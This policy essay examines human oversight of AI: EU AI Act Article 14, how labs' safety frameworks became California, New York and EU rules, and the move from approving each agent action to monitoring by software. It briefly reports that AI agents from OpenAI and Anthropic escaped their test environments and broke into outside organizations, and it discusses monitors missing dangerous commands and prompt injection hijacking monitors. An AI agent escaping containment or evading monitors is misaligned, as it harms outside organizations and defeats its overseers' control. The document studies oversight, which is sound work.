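Article 14 describes oversight more fully than "on the loop" or "supervised autonomy" does, and it is more specific than the Pentagon directive about what the overseer must understand. But it leaves the same gap as in the weapons cases, because it doesn't specify how much time the overseer must have. Suppose an employer gives a recruiter an hour to check an AI system's scores for 300 applicants, or 12 seconds each. The provider has supplied explanations, a warning about automation bias and an override button, and the employer has trained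 the recruiter. The provider and the employer both seem to have met the listed requirements. A regulator who objected would have to argue that 12 seconds is too short for "effective" oversight, or that the employer had not provided the "necessary support".

That argument would be hard to make today. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that no clear standards exist for when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system well enough. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect automation bias to be hard to prove in court, because a single decision is rarely enough evidence. They suggest that experts could examine time stamps, which would at least reveal the recruiter's 12 seconds.

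Even good information may not show whether the overseer failed. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose maker sets a fairness threshold requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. If the tool invites 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which is below the threshold. An overseer may still decide that the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law does not treat such a figure as decisive. So a court could not tell from the figure alone whether an overseer who accepted the list was biased toward the machine or had made a reasonable judgment.

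### Describing a product out of the rule

The Act gives a company's description of its own product more weight in Article 6, which defines high-risk systems. Some systems used in sensitive areas such as education or credit are exempt if they pose no significant risk. One way to qualify is that the system is not "meant to replace or influence" an already completed human assessment without proper human review. Providers judge this themselves before they sell the product, and no regulator has to check first.

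A provider therefore has a reason to present its software as support for a human decision. If it concludes that the software does nothing more, Article 14 doesn't apply, and neither does the duty to address automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely on a system's suggestion even when its maker meant it only as support. They would require providers to consider automation bias before claiming the exception, which seems a sensible and undemanding fix. Senator Kelly's bill on weapons had a similar weakness, since it required supervision only where a weapon's design was suited to supervision.

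EU judges have been less willing to accept a person's formal role as proof of human judgment. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the judges ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it decisively, even though a person at the lender has the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet Article 14 and still break the data protection law. The SCHUFA test is closer to what people usually want from oversight, because it depends on how much the machine's output determined the result.

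### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks such rules can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with research on how people perform as overseers. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote his conclusion that people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". If that is true, a government can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off on its output, and the rule helps "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing them. Green would instead require institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it.

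The best defense of Article 14 is that it regulates the system's design as well as the person who oversees it. A provider cannot comply just by telling its customers to appoint an overseer, because it must also build in tools for understanding and stopping the system. Other articles require accuracy, sound data and records, and Article 14 gives oversight a particular role where risks "persist despite the application of other requirements". Green mostly criticized policies that required a person to oversee an algorithm and little else.

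The reply answers only part of the objection. Better screens and buttons will help an overseer who has time to use them, but Green's point is about what people can do even with those tools. The Act does not expressly require a provider to test whether typical overseers catch the system's errors. Laux and Ruschemeier think the word "effective" implies a duty to check results, and that a warning in the instructions is not enough. If regulators adopt their reading, Article 14 will come much closer to what Green wants. If regulators accept a warning as enough, the recruiter with 12 seconds per applicant will be a fair example of his complaint.

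Article 14 may also place responsibility on the wrong party. Its provision on automation bias binds the provider, yet the deployer controls many causes of that bias, such as workload and tiredness. Legislators discussed moving more of the oversight duty to deployers, but the final Article 14 did not do so. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read as covering the causes a deployer controls.

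### Standards and the 2027 start date

Much of this will depend on harmonised standards, technical documents that turn the Act into requirements a company can measure. Evers expected companies to carry their disagreements with the Commission into the writing of these standards, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that industry can capture the process. IBM had earlier recommended that governments choose standards bodies and treat compliance with their standards as evidence of compliance with the law. The AI Act does roughly that, but EU product-safety law had worked this way for decades, so the Act probably did not take the approach from IBM.

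The standards are late, and the human oversight rule has been delayed along with the other high-risk obligations, which were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the standards were not ready and partly because governments had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when standards and other tools became available. The Parliament and the member states' governments rejected that and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

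The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit and policing, now begin on December 2, 2027. The rules for AI inside products such as medical devices begin on August 2, 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says work on the standards continues. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a guide to applying Article 14.

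With fixed dates, slow work on standards cannot postpone the law again without a new vote, but the law could take effect before anyone has agreed on what effective oversight is. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, so that the requirement rises as the evidence improves. They regard testing every oversight arrangement as the gold standard but doubt that officials would impose the cost. A cheaper standard could require providers to state how many outputs one person can review in an hour and how often test users caught planted errors.

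Many existing products will be exempt at first, because a system already on the market when the rules begin generally has to comply only after a significant change to its design. A company that sells the recruiter's software in November 2027 would have no obligations to that recruiter under Article 14 as long as it left the design unchanged.

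## How frontier labs' safety frameworks became legal duties

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework for their most capable general-purpose models before governments required one. Europe's human oversight rule, by contrast, owed little to companies, because few had promised oversight before officials required it. A safety framework sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. Governments later began to require these frameworks and, in some places, to fine companies that break them. But each company still writes its own thresholds and usually decides whether a model has reached them.

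### What the labs wrote

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, defining levels 2 and 3 in detail. It left level 4 and above mostly blank because it could not yet say what more capable models would need. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

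When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its safety framework in February, it recalled hoping that such frameworks would become industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws". It now says their principles helped to inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic has an interest in making that claim, but the claim is easier to test than most because firms rarely announce a plan to shape the law and later name the laws they say they influenced.

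The idea of a responsible scaling policy came partly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which developed the concept in 2023 and promoted it to several labs. If a law resembles Anthropic's policy, both may draw on METR's work.

### "Frontier AI" as a legal category

The word "frontier", as a label for these companies' models, has a similar history. In July 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks, defined frontier AI as highly capable models that could have dangerous abilities. That month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. By September the British government had a Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it held a summit on the subject at Bletchley Park. California used the word in the title of its 2025 law.

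The label "frontier" directs attention to a few very large models and the catastrophes they might cause, and away from the hiring software that Europe's oversight rule covers. It may also suggest that frontier companies know the field best, which would be a reason to let them write the rules.

Governments adopted developers' word "frontier" more readily than their definition of it, and officials set the legal boundary. California's law covers models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, a threshold President Biden had used in a 2023 order on "dual-use foundation models". The EU avoided the word in its AI Act, which regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure.

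### From Seoul to Brussels

Less than six weeks after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the British government issued a guide to safety practices for the Bletchley summit. The practices it listed included "responsible capability scaling", a phrase close to the title of Anthropic's policy. In May 2024, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organized. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

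The Seoul text was stricter than a general promise to be responsible, since companies agreed, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They were also supposed to consult trusted outsiders on thresholds, including their home governments where appropriate. But no government had to approve a threshold, and a company that broke its commitments faced no penalty. Companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by then.

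The EU gave the idea of safety frameworks legal force through the AI Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. A code of practice explains one way to do it. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from about a thousand participants, including the labs, and published it in July 2025. Companies that sign the code must adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" with risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", and may release a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable".

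The company makes this determination itself, using criteria it wrote, although that last phrase leaves this out. The EU's AI Office receives the framework and can dispute the company's conclusion, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act. The code also requires independent outside evaluators in many cases, though a company can go without them if it searches and finds none qualified. The public gets less information than it did from the labs' voluntary policies, since companies need only publish summaries, and only where these help manage the risk.

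OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and duties that it said went beyond the Act.

The code passes three of the four checks for influence, because the labs' wording came first, the code's tiers match the labs' thresholds, and the labs took part in the drafting. It does not clearly pass the fourth, because other explanations are possible. The Act already required risk assessment, the drafters had the Seoul commitments to work from, and METR's concept was available to everyone. The safest conclusion is that the labs supplied a format that experts found useful for a duty Europe had already created.

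### SB 1047 and the duties that fell away

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's first attempt, SB 1047, in February 2024, and it went further than the labs' frameworks. It would have required developers to have a "written and separate safety and security protocol", much like those frameworks. But it would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. They would have had to be able to shut a model down fully and to hire an outside auditor every year.

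OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it could slow innovation and that such rules belonged to the federal government. Anthropic offered to support the bill if it was amended, and in a July letter asked lawmakers to drop a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and sharply limit lawsuits brought before any harm had happened. In August, Wiener dropped the division, narrowed the power to sue, and publicly credited Anthropic with some of the changes. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill.

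This is some of the clearest evidence of company influence on a text in any of the cases. The request was made in a dated letter, the amendments match it, and the bill's sponsor named their source. But the amendments never became law, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He criticized the frontier category itself, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security".

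A year later Newsom signed a law built on the same category.

### SB 53 and the promise that binds

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened experts, who called for transparency in a June 2025 report. That report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener to add its findings to a new bill, SB 53, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Senate passed SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 and the Assembly by 45 to 7 (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, 2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

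According to the digest that CalMatters reproduces, the law requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The law applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Among other things, they must describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, which leaves the choice of thresholds to the company.

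Lawmakers added several duties that no voluntary framework could create:

- A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.
- It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.
- Employees who report serious dangers have legal protection.

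Lawmakers also left SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models out of SB 53. According to a summary on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, an earlier text of SB 53 included annual audits by independent third parties, but the enacted law requires a company only to describe how it uses outside assessors. It is unclear who asked for that change.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU code, or had testing agreements with the federal government, as complying with California's rules. The final law did a small part of what OpenAI asked by letting the state accept federal standards for incident reports. After Newsom signed the law, Meta called it a positive step.

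The labs' frameworks came before the bill, and its requirements closely match them. But advocacy groups, not companies, sponsored it. A California Legislature analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sources. Advocates and labs agreed on the format, but the advocates wanted more than that. The legislature also had the expert report as a source. Company practice therefore probably shaped what a framework contains, while advocates did most to get the requirement into law.

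Because a lab can be penalized for breaking its own safety framework, a stricter framework can expose it to more liability. Suppose two labs test the same model on a dangerous laboratory procedure, and it succeeds in 8 of 20 trials, or 40 percent. One lab's framework requires stricter safeguards at 25 percent and the other's at 50 percent. If both release the model without those safeguards, the first lab has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty, while the second has complied with its own. A company can also loosen its threshold if it publishes the revised framework with a justification.

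Anthropic's changes are consistent with that incentive but do not prove that it caused them. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, the company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and introduced a safety roadmap with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals. Anthropic says it addresses legal requirements through other documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. It said it made the revision because thresholds had proved ambiguous, Washington had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the highest safeguards alone. GovAI thought it was better to be honest about such limits than to retain commitments nobody would follow, but worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

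### New York's version

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required a written safety protocol and prohibited releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a duty that had failed to become law in California. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticized the bill as too broad and said its fines endangered smaller companies.

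Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite replaced the ban with a published frontier AI framework and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept some rules of its own. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

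Anthropic and OpenAI supported New York's law when Hochul signed it, while calling for a federal one. A political group funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who had sponsored it. The law's final wording came more from California's SB 53 than from any company. The labs' influence was therefore indirect, and California's omissions carried over along with its provisions. SB 53 has since inspired a similar law in Illinois, according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting such laws into practice.

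### The accord that Meta's chief executive drafted

The Trump White House chose a pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mark Zuckerberg conceived and circulated the draft, according to Semafor and Politico reports cited in Stan (2026), *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. He developed the idea after talking with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it, and administration officials helped shape the text. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign.

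Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes the one-page text as calling for "robust internal controls". Zuckerberg used the same phrase to reporters. The companies also agreed to have "independent auditors" assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Because the audit standard is the designers' own intentions, a lab could pass even if a regulator would never accept what it intended.

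The accord shows company influence more clearly than any law in this history, since a company executive wrote the first draft. The strongest rival explanation is that the White House was responding to recent events. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents hacked into other companies, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Those pressures explain why the White House wanted an agreement, but not why it wanted this one. Meta had refused to sign Europe's code 14 months earlier, and its chief executive now offered a text with no penalties.

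In December the companies agreed that by December 31 each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The task force's vice chairs include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon.

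In 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies. Some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology, O'Brien and Miller reported. California's legislature later considered requiring audits but dropped the proposal. The accord again provides for outside auditors, but each company chooses its own and no law requires them.

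In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path toward self-regulation but noted unanswered questions. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler describes the text accurately, but whether that freedom will matter depends on what the auditors may examine and publish, which the accord does not settle.

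| Text | Closest clause to company wording | What officials added | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Thresholds at which risks "would be deemed intolerable" | A promise to stop in the extreme case | Penalties |
| EU code, 2025 | Tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities" | Access for regulators, outside evaluators, fines under the Act | Full publication |
| SB 53, 2025 | "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" | Fines, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Audits and a ban on unreasonable risk |
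| RAISE Act, as rewritten | A published "frontier AI framework" | Reports within 72 hours and a state office | The ban on unreasonable risk in the 2025 bill |
| White House Accord, 2026 | "robust internal controls" | Deadlines, in December | Penalties and a standard for the audits |

### Who decides that a threshold has been met

Anthropic's experience suggests that deciding whether a model has reached a preset capability level is hard even for a company trying to do so. The company found these levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It says it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A less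 cautious company could cite the same ambiguity as a reason to wait, and under SB 53 the state would have trouble proving that the company had broken its framework.

In November 2026, METR, an outside organization, concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic later said that it had met the threshold its policy sets for such acceleration.

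METR, an outside reviewer, publicly disagreed with Anthropic, and the company later declared the threshold met. This is somewhat encouraging for people who favor the framework approach, but it does not prove that METR's findings caused the declaration. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and securities law punishes companies that mislead investors.

The law guaranteed none of this. SB 53 gives METR no right of access to a company that refuses. METR is also not entirely independent of the policy it was checking, because it helped devise that type of policy.

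Anthropic can also change what a threshold means or requires. Its policy went from version 1.0 to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in under three years, and the current version has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So one lab's safeguards can depend partly on how cautious another lab is, and no regulator has to approve the change.

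### Learning from practice or accepting self-written standards

On the favorable reading, lawmakers learned from what companies were already doing. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in bad rules but waiting may leave the public exposed. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state lets them design their safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence and builds its own ability to check it. Requiring what companies already do also avoids impossible demands. For example, Anthropic had shown by 2025 that its level 3 safeguards were feasible. Companies can now also be fined for breaking promises they could once drop without consequence.

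On the unfavorable reading, governments accepted standards that the companies had written for themselves. The best evidence is that neither California nor New York bans the release of unreasonably dangerous models today, although California's legislature passed such a ban in 2024 and New York's did in 2025. In both states the governor insisted on a narrower law, and the labs' frameworks made one easy to write. That does not prove that the companies' language changed anyone's mind. Newsom and Hochul also heard warnings about lost investment, and research on regulatory capture describes many ways to influence officials that do not depend on wording.

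The favorable reading fits the EU better than California. The EU's AI Office can reject a company's claim that a risk is acceptable. California can punish a company for breaking its framework or lying about it, but not for choosing a threshold that is too high. California's $1 million fine is also small for companies of this size and matters mainly for the publicity. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

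Verification could still make California's approach stronger than it looks, but only if officials understand the frameworks well enough to question them, and few people do. Three contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since changed jobs, one moving to the state emergency office that receives incident reports, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including which models and developers count as "frontier". That task does not include judging whether the thresholds in the companies' frameworks are adequate.

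## AI agents: from approving each step to monitoring

Labs were the first to describe how people should supervise AI agents, as they had been with safety frameworks. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. A chatbot's user can read each answer before acting on it, but an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks at the result. OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted people to approve important actions, but they now rely more on monitoring, much of it by other software. Anthropic has also advised governments not to require approval of every action. Regulators have neither clearly accepted nor rejected that advice.

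### How the labs describe oversight

OpenAI staff set out the earlier view in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* in 2023, when few people used agents. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues recommended that users authorize any action too important to get wrong, such as a large, irreversible payment. They called this keeping a "human-in-the-loop", which is the strict sense of the term. Because a user who has to approve many decisions must approve each one quickly, they also asked whether minimum review times could stop approval from becoming a "rubber stamp".

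For less risky actions, Shavit and colleagues suggested a log that the user could check afterwards, or a second AI to monitor the first. They warned that a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads might hijack the monitor too. They also proposed that users always be able to shut the agent down. They thought it might be prudent to keep agents from controlling weapons, which is stricter than the clause in OpenAI's 2026 Pentagon contract.

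In August 2025, Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* listed "keeping humans in control" as its first principle. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, could read files freely but had to ask before it changed code or systems, though users could give it standing permission for routine tasks.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) kept the principle but changed what users approve. Users tune out repeated requests, so in Plan Mode, Claude presents its intended steps and the user approves them all at once. Anthropic described this as moving oversight "from the individual step to the overall strategy". The user is in the loop for the plan, then on the loop, monitoring, while Claude carries it out. The company also wrote that people must "retain meaningful control" over agents. Treaty campaigners use a similar phrase about weapons, but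 they mean control over individual attacks.

Four months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 an automated check would replace user approvals by default in new sessions on most subscription plans, letting safe actions through and blocking risky ones. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In October it said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

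OpenAI has moved in a similar direction, though it has kept more approvals in some places. According to AI Productivity's *How OpenAI Runs Codex Safely Inside Its Own Engineering Org*, in May 2026 the company still required a person's approval before its own coding agent could merge or deploy code. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* describes a later system that monitors an agent's whole sequence of actions and alerts the people overseeing long sessions. In September, OpenAI told members of Congress that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that its end goal for severe problems is a fully autonomous shutdown, which would let software decide when to stop an agent as well. The reason is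 the same one defense companies give for automatic air defense, that a person may be too slow.

| Text | What people do | What software does | Term used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues, 2023 | Approve high-stakes actions, and can shut the agent down | Monitors the agent, in some cases | "human-in-the-loop" |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Approve changes to code or systems | Asks before making them | "humans in control" |
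| Anthropic, April 2026 | Approve a plan, and can step in | Carries out the steps | "human control" |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Step in, or decide when the check keeps blocking | Approves or blocks each action | "auto mode" |

Anthropic thus used "control" both for approving each change and for approving one plan. In its August announcement, it argued that auto mode's automated check is safer than what it calls "manual review", which others can test, but it made no claim about control. In another post, Anthropic wrote that Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. Engineers, it said, must cap the damage an agent could do.

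### How often people approve, interrupt or let agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data on how people supervise the company's agents. Researchers had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, by customers' agents, and also studied Claude Code sessions, including a sample of 500,000. The data run from late 2025 to early 2026.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20 percent of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so over 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concluded that experienced users still oversaw Claude Code, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action.

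The interruptions are weaker evidence of monitoring than they seem. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32 percent), which could include catching a dangerous mistake. The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). The other listed reasons were that the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Anthropic acknowledged that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Because Claude Code asked for approval by default, new users may have been accepting that setting more than choosing how to supervise.

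Anthropic also reported that 73 percent of tool calls "appear to have a human in the loop in some way". This use of "human in the loop" is much looser than the 2023 meaning, because it counts any sign of human involvement. Researchers treat such figures as upper limits because their checks found that Claude had sometimes classified calls as involving a person when none was involved. A lawmaker who read only the 73 percent figure might think that people were approving about three quarters of what agents do.

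By August the company had stronger evidence about how users handle approval requests. Users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's requests to take an action, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. To see whether people were reading the requests, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89 percent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if approving had become a habit.

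In this experiment, human approval added almost nothing as a second layer. Testers refused only 6 commands that got past the software, so the two checks together would have stopped 943, or about 90 percent.

This result calls for caution because the testers worked in a made-up environment, where a bad command could not damage their own projects, and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also benefits from the result, since it says business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 percent more code changes for review. In its comparison of real sessions, serious unrequested harm was also less common in auto mode, occurring in 2.4 percent of sessions compared with 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions. But that comparison covers only sessions Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and users were not randomly assigned to the two modes.

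In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. But he pointed out that auto mode's check still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode had stopped every attack in one outside test, and he described a malicious software package that he doubted any version of the check could catch.

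In February, before this experiment, Anthropic advised policymakers against requiring people to approve every action, writing that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wanted regulators to ask whether people are in a position to monitor agents and intervene effectively.

The August data support the first half of this advice but not the second, because the experiment compared human approval with approval by software. Nobody tested whether a person watching an agent run would notice the dangerous command. Someone who misses it when shown the command and asked to approve it may well miss it in a scrolling log.

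The same announcement contains evidence for an option between the two. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of single actions. Some of them probably just preferred another approach, but they were at least reading the plans. A rule could therefore require approval of plans and irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of tool calls appear irreversible, so such a rule would rarely interrupt people.

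### What users mean by "human control"

If the people who use agents agreed on what "human control" means, officials could rely on that meaning in a rule. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, looked for a shared meaning in two new Reddit communities. Members of r/openclaw discuss an agent that people install and run themselves, and members of r/moltbook discuss a social network where AI agents post and humans mostly observe. The study covers 2,733 posts and comments, nearly all from the week after both groups became active on January 30, 2026.

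Shi and DiFranzo concluded that worries in both r/openclaw and r/moltbook centered on human control, but that the two communities meant different things by it. In r/openclaw it meant limits on what an agent may do, such as permissions, spending caps and a way to undo mistakes. In r/moltbook it had more to do with who is really speaking, whether to trust an agent's posts and who is responsible for them. An approval button would help the first group but do little for the second, which might care more about labels showing who runs an agent.

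The difference between the communities is large, but the evidence about the phrase "human control" is thinner than the title suggests. The researchers used a statistical method that sorts discussions into topics by the words they share, and one analyst then gave each topic a theme, one of which was "human control". The words "control", "oversight" and "approve" are not among the ten leading words for any of the three topics used to compare the communities. The study therefore shows that, over a very short period, the two groups had different concerns that a researcher could reasonably classify as human control. The researchers did not count how often people used the phrase or ask them what they meant.

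### What American agencies have done

In January, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, asked for advice on the security of AI agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury lists human supervision and rules for escalating problems to a person among the request's topics. More than 80 organizations and people, including Anthropic, filed substantive comments. The first lesson the Technology Policy Institute drew from the comments, in *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), was that NIST should extend existing rules rather than build a new regime. In May, NIST published its own account of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues.

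So far, NIST's follow-up has focused more on identifying agents than on supervising them. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second in a series of posts on how to establish which agent is acting and what it may do. OpenAI's 2023 paper had already proposed giving each agent a unique identifier, but managing identities is ordinary cybersecurity work, and NIST would probably have taken it up anyway.

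American agencies came closest to the labs' account of oversight in October, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments during the summer and broken into outside organizations. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks "with limited human supervision". The agencies therefore take limited supervision as the starting point. They ask companies to monitor for unexpected activity, check that the monitors work, and shut down undesired activity. None of the ten headings is about approving an agent's actions.

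The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, compromises limits that the operator set, including those meant "to ensure human oversight". Because the definition depends on the operator's own limits, a company that sets few of them would have fewer incidents to report. Similarly, a lab that sets a high threshold in its safety framework has fewer commitments it could break.

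This text resembles the labs' recent statements, and the labs could have influenced it through NIST's request for comments. But the agencies say they based the practices on existing cybersecurity guidance, in which monitoring and incident response were standard long before companies sold AI agents. That explains the resemblance at least as well as company influence does.

Some members of Congress doubt that monitoring by the companies is enough. Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity before the main incident and that the company had let its tests continue. If so, the monitoring worked, but the people who could have acted on its warnings failed to do so. A bill by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let officials order companies to shut down models that endanger lives or the economy, according to Lieu's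 office. The bill would add government oversight, whereas OpenAI's solution is more automation.

### What the EU has done

The EU has no separate rules for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's existing definitions cover them, and that a model's autonomy can count toward classing it as a systemic risk. It calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage". According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would assess an agentic system as a whole and treat human oversight as a condition of compliance. But Article 14, the oversight rule for high-risk systems, leaves open whether a person must approve each output or only monitor. An agent that a person monitors attentively without approving each output might therefore comply, but this won't be known before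 the rule starts to apply in December 2027.

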